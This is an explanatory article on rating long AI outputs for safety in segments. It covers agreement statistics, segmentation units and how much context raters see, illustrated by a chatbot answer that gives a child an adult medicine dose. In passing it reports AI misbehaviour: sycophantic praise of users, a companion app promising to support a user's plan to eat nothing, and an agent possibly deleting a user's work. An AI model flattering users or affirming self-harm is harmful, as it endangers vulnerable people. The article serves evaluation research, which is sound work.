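# Segment-by-segment human rating of long AI outputs for safety grading

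## What segment-level safety rating is

In segment-level safety rating, people judge a long AI output by rating its parts separately. The output may be a many-page answer to a question or the record of what a software agent did during a task. A segment is any piece that gets its own rating, such as a clause, a sentence, a paragraph, a single agent step or a window of several steps. In whole-output rating, which is more common, a person (called a rater or, in many papers, an annotator) reads everything and gives one answer. Both methods end in a safety grade, the final verdict on the output, but segment-level rating bases that grade on the separate ratings of the parts.

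Before releasing a model, a developer needs safety grades to find out how often it produces harmful output and whether it does so more often than the previous version. Researchers ask the same about models already on the market. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases, with raters scoring every response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The first phase alone took 47,408 ratings of 2,904 responses, about 16 for each.

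Safety benchmarks also need grades, since each is a fixed collection of test items with labels that someone has to supply or at least check. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), trained raters scored 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses in four categories: sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. A response counts as harmful overall if it reaches the lowest harmful level in any category. The raters therefore judged each kind of harm separately, but they did not divide the response into segments. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, a language model wrote the labels and ten people checked each item. Their individual verdicts matched the label 88.1% of the time for the original queries and 72.6% for responses. The responses were deliberately built to fall near the line between safe and unsafe, so the lower figure isn't evidence that length affects agreement.

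Safety grades also become training data. A reward model learns from human ratings to score behaviour, and its scores are then used to train another model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which the reward model takes the prompt and the complete response and returns one number.

With software agents, raters grade a trajectory, which is the full record of the states and actions of an agent, a robot or a car. Robotics researchers often show raters only a clip, which is a short stretch of a trajectory. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, two raters each gave a single verdict on each of 216 trajectories and agreed on 210. Under the test's rules, a trajectory is unsafe if the agent makes an unsafe commitment at any point, even if the task later fails for some other reason. So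 the raters had to look for an unsafe step, but the verdict doesn't show which step it was.

### An example: the feverish child

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child's fever and gets a 2,400-word answer. Someone cuts it into 12 segments of about 200 words. Ten give sound advice on things like fluids, rest and when to see a doctor. Segment 4 gives the correct adult dose of a common fever medicine, but segment 9 says the child can take the same amount.

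A rater who reads the whole answer and catches the error will call the answer unsafe, but one who skims, or who weighs one bad line against eleven good segments, may not. The first hope is that splitting the answer will make raters agree more, because they are less likely to skim 200 words and will differ less in how they weigh good against bad.

Another hope is that segment ratings will help with localization, which means identifying which part of an output is unsafe or where an error began. If a rater gives a 2,400-word output the single label "unsafe", the developer has to search for the fault. The search takes longer with agents, whose records now run to more than 150 steps.

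Segment ratings could also help with training. Reinforcement learning researchers call a single reward at the end of a text sparse. A model could learn from such a reward that the fever answer was bad, but not that segments 1 to 3 were fine. Xiao and Zhu describe an alternative in which each segment gets its own reward and the total is their sum. They also give reasons why the single reward has worked as well as it has. Training algorithms already pass it back to earlier steps, and human verdicts on a finished text tend to be informative because the quality of a step may only be clear from the whole text. They add that human ratings of segments are hard to get.

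The main worry about splitting an output is context dependence, which means that the correct rating of a segment depends on what appears elsewhere in the output or the conversation. Segment 4 is accurate and, by itself, harmless. Segment 9 by itself is hardly a claim, since a rater who sees only those 200 words cannot know what "the same amount" refers to. Two conscientious raters could mark all 12 segments safe, agree perfectly, and both be wrong. It is also not obvious which segment a rater should flag. Segment 9 contains the dangerous conclusion, but a rater might reasonably flag segment 4 too, for giving an adult dose to someone who asked about a child.

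In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) met the same difficulty in judging whether a source document supports what a model wrote. In their example, a user and a system are chatting about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system says "he was 25 years old". To check that sentence, a rater must first turn it into one that stands alone, saying that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Showing raters the earlier turns solves this problem. But two passages that are each supported by the source may still mislead together, for instance if they put events in the wrong order, so the team had raters judge whole summaries.

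The team's second reason for rating whole outputs was that one unsupported span makes the whole output unsupported, so a yes-or-no question about the whole was enough. That is already a combination rule, which turns segment ratings into one grade. Under the rule "unsafe if any segment is", the fever answer is unsafe because of segment 9, provided a rater has marked it. Averaging the ratings would score the same answer 11 out of 12. Much depends on the base rate, the share of segments (or of outputs) that are unsafe. In the fever answer it is one in 12, about 8%, if only segment 9 counts.

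### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how closely raters' independent ratings of the same item match. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. It makes raters look more reliable than they are when nearly everything is safe. Someone who marked all 12 segments safe without reading them would match a careful rater on 11, or 92%. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for blacking out sensitive text, has the same problem at the level of single words, because most of a document needs no redaction and a labeler can look reliable by calling everything safe.

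Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the numerator as the agreement beyond chance and the denominator as the value the numerator would take if the raters agreed on everything.

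Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a small case. Two obstetricians each classify the same 20 fetal heart-rate traces. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they split on the other 3, so $p_o$ = 17/20 = 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other calls 45% abnormal. Chance would therefore have them agree on $p_e$ = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the traces, and

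$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The two obstetricians disagreed 0.31 times as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is the usual version for three or more raters.

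Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a way to tell how far one can trust a set of ratings to represent something real. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, explains that alpha's main attraction is flexibility. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. It also estimates chance a little differently from Cohen's kappa, pooling all the raters' labels and correcting for small samples. For the two obstetricians the difference is negligible, and alpha is also 0.69.

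Safety papers often report raw percentage agreement alongside a figure corrected for chance, and similar percentages can accompany quite different corrected figures. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a dataset on when a system should step in, two raters agreed on 90.99% of the 5,748 items where both had chosen either "warn" or "review", with a Cohen's kappa of 0.817. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge all agreed on 90.29% of 1,050 prompt-response pairs, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.72. The comparison is loose because the number of raters differs, but harmful responses are also rare in the second dataset, which tends to lower kappa.

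Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues had two experts agree on answers for 50 summaries, then compared their trained raters' answers with the experts'. On whether a summary was understandable, the raters agreed moderately with one another but no better than chance with the experts (alpha −0.04). Their agreement with the experts was much higher on whether the source supported the summary (alpha 0.61).

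### Two early observations on length

The same attribution study contains an early sign that raters agree less on longer outputs. Five raters judged each item, first on whether they could understand it without seeing the source, then on whether the source supported all of it. Agreement, measured by alpha, was generally lowest on news summaries, at 0.46 for the first question and 0.69 for the second. On two sets of conversational answers and one set of table descriptions, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 for the first question and from 0.74 to 0.79 for the second. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the longer text perhaps made summaries harder to rate.

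Other explanations are possible. The length of the source may matter as much as the length of the output. Raters had to check each summary against an entire news article, and by the end of the study they were still spending about 264 seconds on each summary, compared with 73 on a conversational answer. On the second question, percentage agreement for summaries was 89%, the same as for one of the conversational sets and one point higher than for the other. The lower alpha relative to those sets therefore comes from the correction for chance, not from more frequent disagreement.

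Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, found a similar pattern in stories. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence and three other qualities, and the authors correlated each rater's score with the mean of the other two. For coherence, the correlation was 0.81 on five-sentence stories, 0.70 on ten-sentence stories and 0.54 on news stories of around 20 sentences. Correlations for the other four qualities also fell as the stories got longer. The trend was less consistent in a second group of raters, recruited at a university. The longest stories had the lowest or joint lowest correlation on four of the five qualities, but the ten-sentence stories sometimes had higher correlations than the five-sentence ones.

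Neither study isolates the effect of length. Rashkin and colleagues compared different tasks. The stories in the other study came from three datasets: everyday anecdotes, fiction written to online prompts, and news. The mix of authors also changed, from six models plus humans for the shortest stories to three models plus humans for the longest, and a correlation depends on how widely the quality of the stories varies. One of those three models, GPT-3, wrote "long" news stories that averaged only 147 words, while the human ones averaged about 500. Neither team cut a long output into pieces and compared ratings of the pieces with ratings of the whole, so even if length has a real effect, the studies don't show whether splitting would remove it.

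## Where to cut the output

The unit used to split an output largely determines how much work the raters have. Each rater would give the 2,400-word fever answer one rating as a whole, or about 120 ratings if they rated every sentence and the sentences averaged 20 words.

### The possible units

A clause is about the smallest piece worth rating, and rating by clause helps when one sentence makes two points. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026), a collection of college instructors' comments on student essays, gives the example "This paragraph is well-written, but try to make it more concise". The sentence contains a compliment and a suggestion, and a rater might accept one and reject the other. Researchers who rate summaries have also used units of about this size. The fever answer might yield 240 clauses, and many would make no sense alone. For example, "Give ibuprofen"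 and "unless the child is dehydrated" are separate clauses, but a rater needs to see both to judge either.

Sentences are more practical, because software can find nearly all of them and give every rater the same list. But they vary a lot in how much they contain. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that sentence-level labels were incomplete or wrong when a sentence had an implicit meaning nested inside an explicit one. Long sentences also caused disagreement, even among raters with very good English.

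A paragraph usually keeps a claim together with its reasons and caveats, and the fever answer has only 24 paragraphs at 100 words each. But a rater who marks a paragraph safe is vouching for every sentence in it. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how well people agree on errors in translations, mostly in long segments. Agreement on which segments were free of errors was just 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They suspect that several paragraphs of near-perfect text always contain some small blemish that one rater counts and another doesn't. Error-free segments were also fairly rare in this data, which makes a high score harder to reach. Cutting by topic avoids depending on the writer's layout, but someone has to decide where each topic ends.

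A conversation is already divided into turns, each with a single author. But a rater can't judge a turn such as "yes, that's fine" without the question before it. A long answer is also a single turn, so cutting by turn leaves the fever answer whole.

An agent's log also comes already divided into steps. Rating every step of a 150-step record takes 150 ratings per rater, many of them for routine actions like opening a file. Raters also lack context when they see one step at a time. Whether deleting a folder is tidying up or destroying someone's work depends on what the user asked for 80 steps earlier. Grouping the steps in tens reduces the work to 15 ratings and gives raters a little more context, but a low rating then doesn't show which of the ten steps went wrong.

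Cutting the output into fixed-length windows requires no knowledge of the content, so it is fast and leaves no room for the researcher's own preferences. It also splits material that belongs together. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that 30-second windows of a radio talk show may separate questions from their answers and leave pieces that nobody can interpret.

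Finally, raters can mark any span of text they object to. The fever answer might then need only one or two marks. Each rater still has to read all 2,400 words, and an unmarked passage could mean that the rater approved it or skimmed it. Raters also can't mark something that is missing. If the fever answer never told the parent when to call a doctor, that would be a serious fault, but there would be no text to mark. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining span marking with another method for omissions.

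### The fever answer cut three ways

Suppose the fever answer also contains two pieces of good advice that each need a qualification. One sentence recommends ibuprofen every six to eight hours, and the next warns against giving it to a dehydrated child. One paragraph explains how to care for a feverish child at home, and the next says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor straight away. The answer still contains the dangerous pair: the adult dose in segment 4 and "the same amount" in segment 9, about 1,000 words later.

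| Cut | Segments | Ibuprofen and its warning | Home care and the exception for babies | Adult dose and "the same amount" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | about 120 | separated | separated | separated |
| Paragraph | about 24 | together | separated | separated |
| Every 200 words | 12 | usually together | together about half the time | separated |

Whether fixed windows keep related text together depends on chance. With a boundary every 200 words, a two-sentence passage of 30 words has about a 15% chance of being split, and two statements 100 words apart have a 50% chance of landing in different windows.

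Separating related parts of an answer can hide an error, as in the dosing case. It can also make good advice look unsafe, as when a rater sees the ibuprofen sentence without its warning. Using paragraphs instead of sentences as segments fixes the ibuprofen case, but no reasonable segment length fixes the dosing case, so raters would also need to see other parts of the answer.

### A direct test on video

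*How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion* (Ceccaldi, Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues, 2022) compared different ways of cutting the same video recordings, though not for safety grading. The 12 recordings, each a little under a minute long, showed small groups negotiating how to split a sum of money. Fixed windows of 8, 15 and 21 seconds gave 73, 47 and 33 segments. Starting a new segment whenever the speaker or the argument changed, which is close to cutting by dialogue turn, gave 61 segments averaging 8 seconds. A psychologist also cut the recordings wherever several aspects of the scene changed at once, counting a change in the group's goals double. This method, the nearest equivalent to cutting by topic, gave 30 segments averaging 21 seconds.

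Ninety-nine volunteers then rated how cohesive the groups seemed. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, which also has a maximum of 1, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every cut. This version of the measure describes the average of several raters, so any two individuals probably agreed less. Still, agreement was too similar across the cuts to favor one over another.

The researchers also compared the volunteers' scores with those of an expert who had watched each recording whole. For social cohesion, the speaker-based segments had a mean squared error of 25.4, against 6.9 for the 21-second windows. The psychologist's segments came in between, at 13.8, and did not differ significantly from either. For cohesion around the task, no differences were significant. So raters of short segments can agree closely with one another and still miss what someone would conclude from the whole.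 Because the speaker-based segments were also much shorter and the 8-second windows were not part of this comparison, we can't tell whether the type of boundary or the length was responsible.

### When raters draw the boundaries

In all five of those cuts, the volunteers received finished segments. Cutting before rating means everyone judges the same items, so kappa and alpha work in the usual way. Raters who draw their own boundaries can follow the content, but they don't share a common list of items. One rater may mark two spans and another five, in different places. Kasner and colleagues point out that Cohen's kappa doesn't apply in that situation.

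If every word is treated as an item instead, percentage agreement depends on how much unmarked text is counted. Suppose Rater A marks the 20-word sentence in segment 9 that says the child can take the same amount, and Rater B marks that sentence and the next one, 40 words in total. They disagree about 20 words, so their agreement is 90% over the 200-word segment and 99% over the whole answer.

Overlap scores ignore the text that neither rater marked. B marked all of A's span, a share of 1, and A marked half of B's, a share of 0.5. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares:

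$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} = 0.67$$

The score would be 0 if only identical spans counted and 1 if any shared character were enough. *Counting on Consensus* cautions that there is no standard scale for judging overlap scores, because they depend heavily on choices like these. They are more useful for comparing two sets of instructions on the same task.

F1 also doesn't correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing, the version of alpha designed for drawn boundaries, makes this correction by comparing the length of text on which two overlapping marks fail to match, here 20 words, with the mismatch expected by chance. Sliding a 20-word mark past a 40-word mark through every position where they overlap gives an average mismatch of (20² + 40²)/(20 + 40), or 33.3 words. Alpha is therefore 1 − 20/33.3 = 0.40, noticeably lower than the F1 of 0.67. If the raters also name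 the kind of harm, an overlap with different names adds to the mismatch.

Boundaries can make a large difference to how well raters agree. In *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020), raters marked and labelled arguments in reviews of scientific papers. Where their marks overlapped, they agreed well on the label, with an alpha of 0.861. A related alpha that also accounts for how much the marks overlapped was only 0.568.

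Translation raters agree even less. Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of 0.51 between people marking errors, even when a single shared character counted as a match, and 0.43 when they scored by the number of shared characters. Raters marking errors in answers to questions also have trouble agreeing on exact spans.

In safety rating, most texts should end up with no marks, but F1 does not count agreement when both raters correctly leave a text unmarked. Kasner and colleagues therefore add a separate score for texts on which at least one rater marked nothing. The score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of spans the other rater marked, so a text scores 1 if neither rater marked anything and 0.5 if one rater marked a single span.

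Some teams have people agree on the boundaries first and judge the pieces afterwards. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues wrote a detailed guide to splitting feedback into single points, and two graduate students applied it independently to more than 50 comments. Their boundaries matched with an F1 of 0.96. They scored 0.073 on WindowDiff, which slides a small window along the text and counts how often the two versions have different numbers of boundaries inside it, where 0 is perfect. This suggests people can draw boundaries consistently when the rule is clear. But the comments were brief, with units of about 20 words, and "one point about the writing" is probably easier to recognize than "one unsafe idea" spread over several paragraphs.

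### Rating single sentences

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared whole responses with single sentences on one narrow problem, chatbots that flatter their users. Two authors independently labelled 1,909 sentences as praising the user as a person, praising the user's effort, praising the user's answer, or containing no praise. To measure intensity, they picked the strongest and weakest sentences from groups of four that contained praise. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.62 for the labels and 0.75 for intensity, where it was weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

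The authors then used these labels to compare judges that were language models, not people. GPT-5.4 judged praise in three ways: on the whole response at once, on single sentences with the type and intensity of praise labelled together, and on single sentences with a separate request for each. They conclude that whole-response judging was best at detecting praise and that joint sentence labelling was best at rating its intensity.

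The figures support the conclusion about intensity better than the one about detection. For detection, the best kappa was almost the same with whole responses (0.686) and joint sentence labelling (0.693). For intensity, joint sentence labelling reached a weighted kappa of 0.621, compared with 0.574 for whole responses and 0.544 for separate requests. Giving the model example phrases for each level of intensity made more difference than how the response was divided, raising the joint sentence score from 0.446 to 0.621. These results don't show how human raters would respond to the same change.

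The team could tell from single sentences whether praise was present, but went back to whole responses to judge whether it was excessive. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but not an engineer who has done the same, and the sentence alone doesn't show who is being praised. Two authors judged 1,000 whole responses, using the user's message and a description of the user, and agreed with a kappa of 0.74.

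Safety researchers have also split up, sentence by sentence, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. For *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025) collected the reasoning of four models in response to about 500 harmful prompts and split it into 52,473 sentences. Each sentence could receive up to three of 20 behaviour labels, such as stating a legal concern, speculating about the user's motive or giving details of a harmful method. The researchers needed to know exactly where each behaviour occurred so that they could look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany it.

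Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned all the labels, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. Reasoning with sentences labelled as detailing a harmful method tended to precede more harmful answers, and reasoning with sentences labelled as suggesting safe alternatives tended to precede less harmful ones, but a model also scored the harmfulness of the answers. The dataset shows that labelling at this scale is feasible, but it does not show that people would agree on the labels.

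### Signs of a bad cut

If raters keep asking for more text, the segments are probably too small. Ceccaldi and colleagues suspected that their segments were too short for volunteers who didn't know the rules of the game to judge whether the players shared a goal. If raters can answer "can't tell from this", a team can count how often they need more text. That count will still miss segments that look complete but aren't, such as segment 4 of the fever answer.

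A segment that contains both a safe and an unsafe claim is too large or cut in the wrong place. Vennemeyer and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with "You're really smart, and that's a great argument", which praises both the person and the argument. They told raters to go by the main emphasis. That instruction would be dangerous in safety rating, because one wrong dose is rarely the main emphasis of a paragraph.

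If most segments contain nothing to judge, they are probably too short. In Chacón Menke and colleagues' data, the two most common labels were planning the next step of reasoning and stating a fact. The label for intending to comply with a harmful request appeared only 168 times, about once in 300 sentences, although every prompt was harmful. In the fever answer, cutting by sentence lowers the share of unsafe segments from one in 12 to one in 120, so a rater who marks everything safe reaches 99% agreement instead of 92%.

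Filtering out segments with no problems before human rating can save money. Almaghout and colleagues cite a translation experiment in which AI assistance cut the annotation budget by 24% by setting aside segments without errors. But a safety filter that checked segments one at a time would probably set aside segment 4.

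## How much of the output each rater should see

After cutting an output into segments, a team has to decide how much of it to show each rater. A rater can rate segment 9 of the fever answer while seeing only that segment's 200 words or all 2,400 words of the answer. The choice affects which errors raters can catch, how long they take and how tired they get.

### Four displays

At minimum, a rater sees one segment at a time, usually mixed in random order with segments from other outputs. Translation researchers judged machine output this way for years, sentence by sentence. This is quick, but raters can't detect errors that depend on another part of the text.

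Raters can also read the earlier segments before scoring each one. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large yearly comparison of translation systems, and in 2019 its raters scored news articles sentence by sentence in the original order. Each screen showed one sentence, which raters scored before seeing the next. They couldn't go back, so they had to remember the earlier sentences. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) criticizes this setup because raters need both the earlier and the later sentences. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), raters saw one sentence on either side of the one they were scoring.

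The third display keeps the whole output visible while the rater scores each segment. WMT adopted it in 2020 for most translations out of English, putting the full article on one scrolling page. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared that year's ratings with those from 2019. Raters took 68% longer with the full page. They seem to have read ahead, since they spent 86 seconds on the first three sentences of an article and 51 on the last three, compared with 52 and 42 in 2019. They could also change earlier scores, but revised only 1.9% of them. The articles and translation systems differed between the years, which may explain some of the extra time.

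In the fourth display, the rater reads the whole output first, then goes back to rate each segment. Only this display guarantees that the rater has seen the end before judging the beginning, but the rater has to read most of the text twice.

The total amount of reading depends on how the segments are divided among raters. If one person rates the entire fever answer, they read about 2,400 words with any of the first three displays, plus any looking back or ahead, and about 4,800 if they read the whole answer first. If 12 people rate one segment each, they read a total of 2,400 words when they see only their own segments, 15,600 when they also see the earlier text, and at least 28,800 when everyone sees the full answer. Context therefore adds much less reading when one rater handles all the segments of an output. However, the ratings are then less independent, since someone who dislikes segment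 2 may be harsher on segment 3.

### Translations judged by sentence and by article

In 2018, the developers of a Chinese-to-English translation system reported that raters who scored sentences in isolation found no significant difference between its output and professional translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested whether showing raters isolated sentences could explain this result in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018).

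They had professional translators choose between a human and a machine translation of the same text, with ties allowed. The text was either a randomly drawn sentence or a whole news article. Articles in the collection averaged about eight sentences. Four translators judged adequacy (how well the translation expressed the Chinese original), and four others judged fluency from the English alone. Each rated 50 articles and 104 sentences, plus some scrambled items to catch careless raters. The researchers later dropped the sentence ratings of half the translators, who had also read the articles that some of their sentences came from.

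Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, analyze the same choices:

| Question | Text judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
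| Fluency | Whole article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On adequacy, the machine translation's small lead on single sentences could easily be chance (p = 0.244), but the human translation's lead on whole articles was significant. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

In one article, the machine translated the name of the same event as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has little reason to suspect the error that reading both would reveal. To see how common such errors are, one bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences in context. Twelve of the machine's sentences (8%) and six of the human translator's had an error that only the wider context revealed and that fitted no other category.

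The experiment is limited evidence about how much text to show raters. Pairs of translators agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32, and the 208 sentence ratings for adequacy came from only two people. The result also depended on the human translation. The team repeated the test with a second professional translation, which an editor had polished heavily, losing some content. This time the preference for the machine on adequacy rose with context, from 34.6% for sentences to 41.0% for articles.

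A bigger problem is that the translators saw more text and also gave one verdict per article instead of one per sentence. Results from WMT 2019, which Läubli and colleagues cite for an English-to-Czech system, partly separate the effects of these two differences. The human translation led by 11 to 22% in standardized scores when raters judged sentences alone, by 24% when they judged sentences in order, and by 39% when they judged whole documents. Seeing the earlier sentences therefore accounted for only part of the increase. But raters who judged sentences in order could not see the later ones, so these figures don't show how much of the increase would come from showing raters the full page.

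The 2020 recommendations advise researchers to evaluate whole documents rather than sentences. For safety grading, that would mean giving up segment ratings, which can show where the fault lies. A compromise is to have raters rate each segment with the full text in view.

### Wrong verdicts and tired raters

*Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) tested that compromise. Eight professional translators rated 513 sentences from 14 short documents, including news, a talk, book excerpts and product reviews. Each translator rated some sentences in isolation, in random order, and others with the full text available.

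Castilho calls a verdict a misevaluation when it is wrong because the rater lacked context. *Bringing Context into MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2025), which looks back on these experiments, reports many misevaluations among isolated sentences but gives no rate, so the 8% above is the nearest available figure. Most of the examples involve ambiguity. For instance, Portuguese has different words for "thank you" depending on whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and raters can rarely tell from the sentence alone which one is right. Castilho observes that translators tend to accept a fluent translation when they can't tell whether the meaning is correct. They also tended to agree more on isolated sentences, possibly because they were all giving the benefit of the doubt.

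The 2025 paper describes a classroom version with 68 master's students in two groups. They rated sentences alone, then read the full documents and rated the same sentences again. This is one of the few trials in which raters read the whole document before rating. Many students reported that their first scores had been too high. In one such sentence, the writer planned to have a son turn "the legs" around, and without context the legs could belong to a person or a piece of furniture. Others began with "they", which has different written forms in Chinese for people and for things. This was a teaching exercise that used sentences chosen because they depended on context, and it did not control for the effect of seeing them twice. It shows how the errors arise but provides little evidence of how common they are.

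Seeing more text did not necessarily make rating more tiring. On a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring at all), Castilho's eight translators gave 3.75 to rating isolated sentences and 4.62 to rating sentences within a full text. They also found the original much easier to understand in context (5.75 against 4.37, where 6 is very easy). In an earlier phase, five translators gave each full text a single overall judgment, and they found this more tiring than rating single sentences (1.8 against 3.2). The tiring part may therefore have been choosing one score for a text of mixed quality. One of the eight said a single score was hard to choose because some texts had excellent sentences but missed key words.

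The students disagreed more about which was harder. Some said isolated sentences, because they struggled to judge anything beyond grammar, and others said reading the whole document and checking it for consistency. Castilho's documents averaged 37 sentences, and the fever answer has about 120, so raters may tire sooner on an output that long.

### Harmful language

Research on harmful comments is closer to safety grading than translation is, and it shows that context can move a verdict in either direction.

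Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two separate groups of crowd workers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw each comment alone. The other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic and four became non-toxic.

That matters more than it sounds because very few comments were toxic to begin with. Workers without context flagged 11 comments and workers with context flagged 16. Only seven comments were flagged by both groups, so the workers without context missed nine that the other group flagged. Some of those differences probably come from having different people in each group, and the study had no third group to show how much labels vary when the display stays the same. A larger comparison, with 10,000 different comments for each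 display, also found more toxicity with context (1.5% against 0.6%). Context did not increase agreement between workers. On a sample of 123 comments, alpha was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it.

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets visible. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets alone. The workers called 10% of the tweets abusive in context and 18% alone. Much of the difference involved swearing. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 for isolated tweets and 0.39 for tweets in context, since the conversation often showed that friends were joking.

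The two results can be reconciled. Without context, raters have to judge the surface of the text, so they flag a friendly tweet that contains a swear word and pass a polite comment that is an insult in context. Whether context raises or lowers the number of flags depends on which error is more common, so a safety team can't assume that raters who see less of the output will err on the side of caution.

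Context also helps raters tell hate from opposition to hate. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), crowd workers labelled comments with and without the comment they replied to. Of the comments labelled as opposing hate in context, only 26% got the same label without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hateful. Raters could similarly mislabel a chatbot answer that repeats a dangerous claim in order to correct it, if the claim and the correction fall in different segments.

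*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) is the most careful test of how context affects agreement between raters. Ten experienced raters labelled 10,759 YouTube comments as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. They first labelled comments in whole discussion threads, then two weeks later labelled isolated comments in random order. Two people rated each comment in each round, and nobody rated the same comment twice. Median agreement between each rater and the others, measured by alpha, was 0.617 in context and 0.582 out of context. Agreement was higher in context for eight of the ten raters, and it improved more for replies than for comments that started a thread.

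The gain is real but modest. The change in labels may matter more for safety, because raters who saw comments in isolation were more likely to label them free of hate speech, especially comments inciting violence. The researchers describe the costs of the two rounds as comparable. Raters who work through a thread have to read every comment anyway, so the context for one comment is often the comment they have just rated.

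Showing more context only helps if raters use it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, they tended to ignore all of them. The team went back to showing a single previous comment and asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic, so that workers had to read it.

### Replies from AI companions

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used simulated users with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder to test Replika, a companion app. The conversations produced 1,674 pairs of a user message and a reply. Each reply was judged in light of the preceding message and the situation, and 15.2% were labeled harmful.

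It would be hard for raters to label Replika's replies sensibly without seeing the user's messages. For example, when a user planned to eat nothing for a day, Replika promised, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and whether that was harmful depended heavily on what the user had just said. Supportive replies were harmful 71.8% of the time after a user stated an intention to do something risky, compared with 13.8% after a user expressed a harmful belief.

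GPT-5 assigned the labels, and the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand as a check. GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.8% of those pairs. But 15.2% of replies were harmful, so if the hand-labelled pairs had a similar mix, calling every reply safe would have scored about 84.8%. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5 recognizes harmful replies, even when it can see the preceding message.

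For a companion app, whose replies averaged 38 words, the preceding message often provides most of the context a rater needs. In the fever answer, the preceding message is the parent's question, but the context the rater needs is 1,000 words away within the answer.

### The fever answer under each display

| Display | Segment 4 (the adult dose) | Segment 9 ("the same amount") |
|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | Looks safe | The amount is unknown |
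| With earlier text | Probably looks safe | Unsafe, if the rater remembers segment 4 |
| Whole answer visible | Unsafe only if the rater reads ahead | Unsafe, if the rater remembers or looks back |
| Whole answer read first | The rater may already know where it leads | Unsafe, if the rater connects the two |

A rater can catch the error at segment 9 if they can see all the text before it. Seeing only segment 8 isn't enough, because it doesn't include the dose. In the WMT 2019 version, which shows one segment per screen with no way back, the rater would have to remember the dose from five segments earlier.

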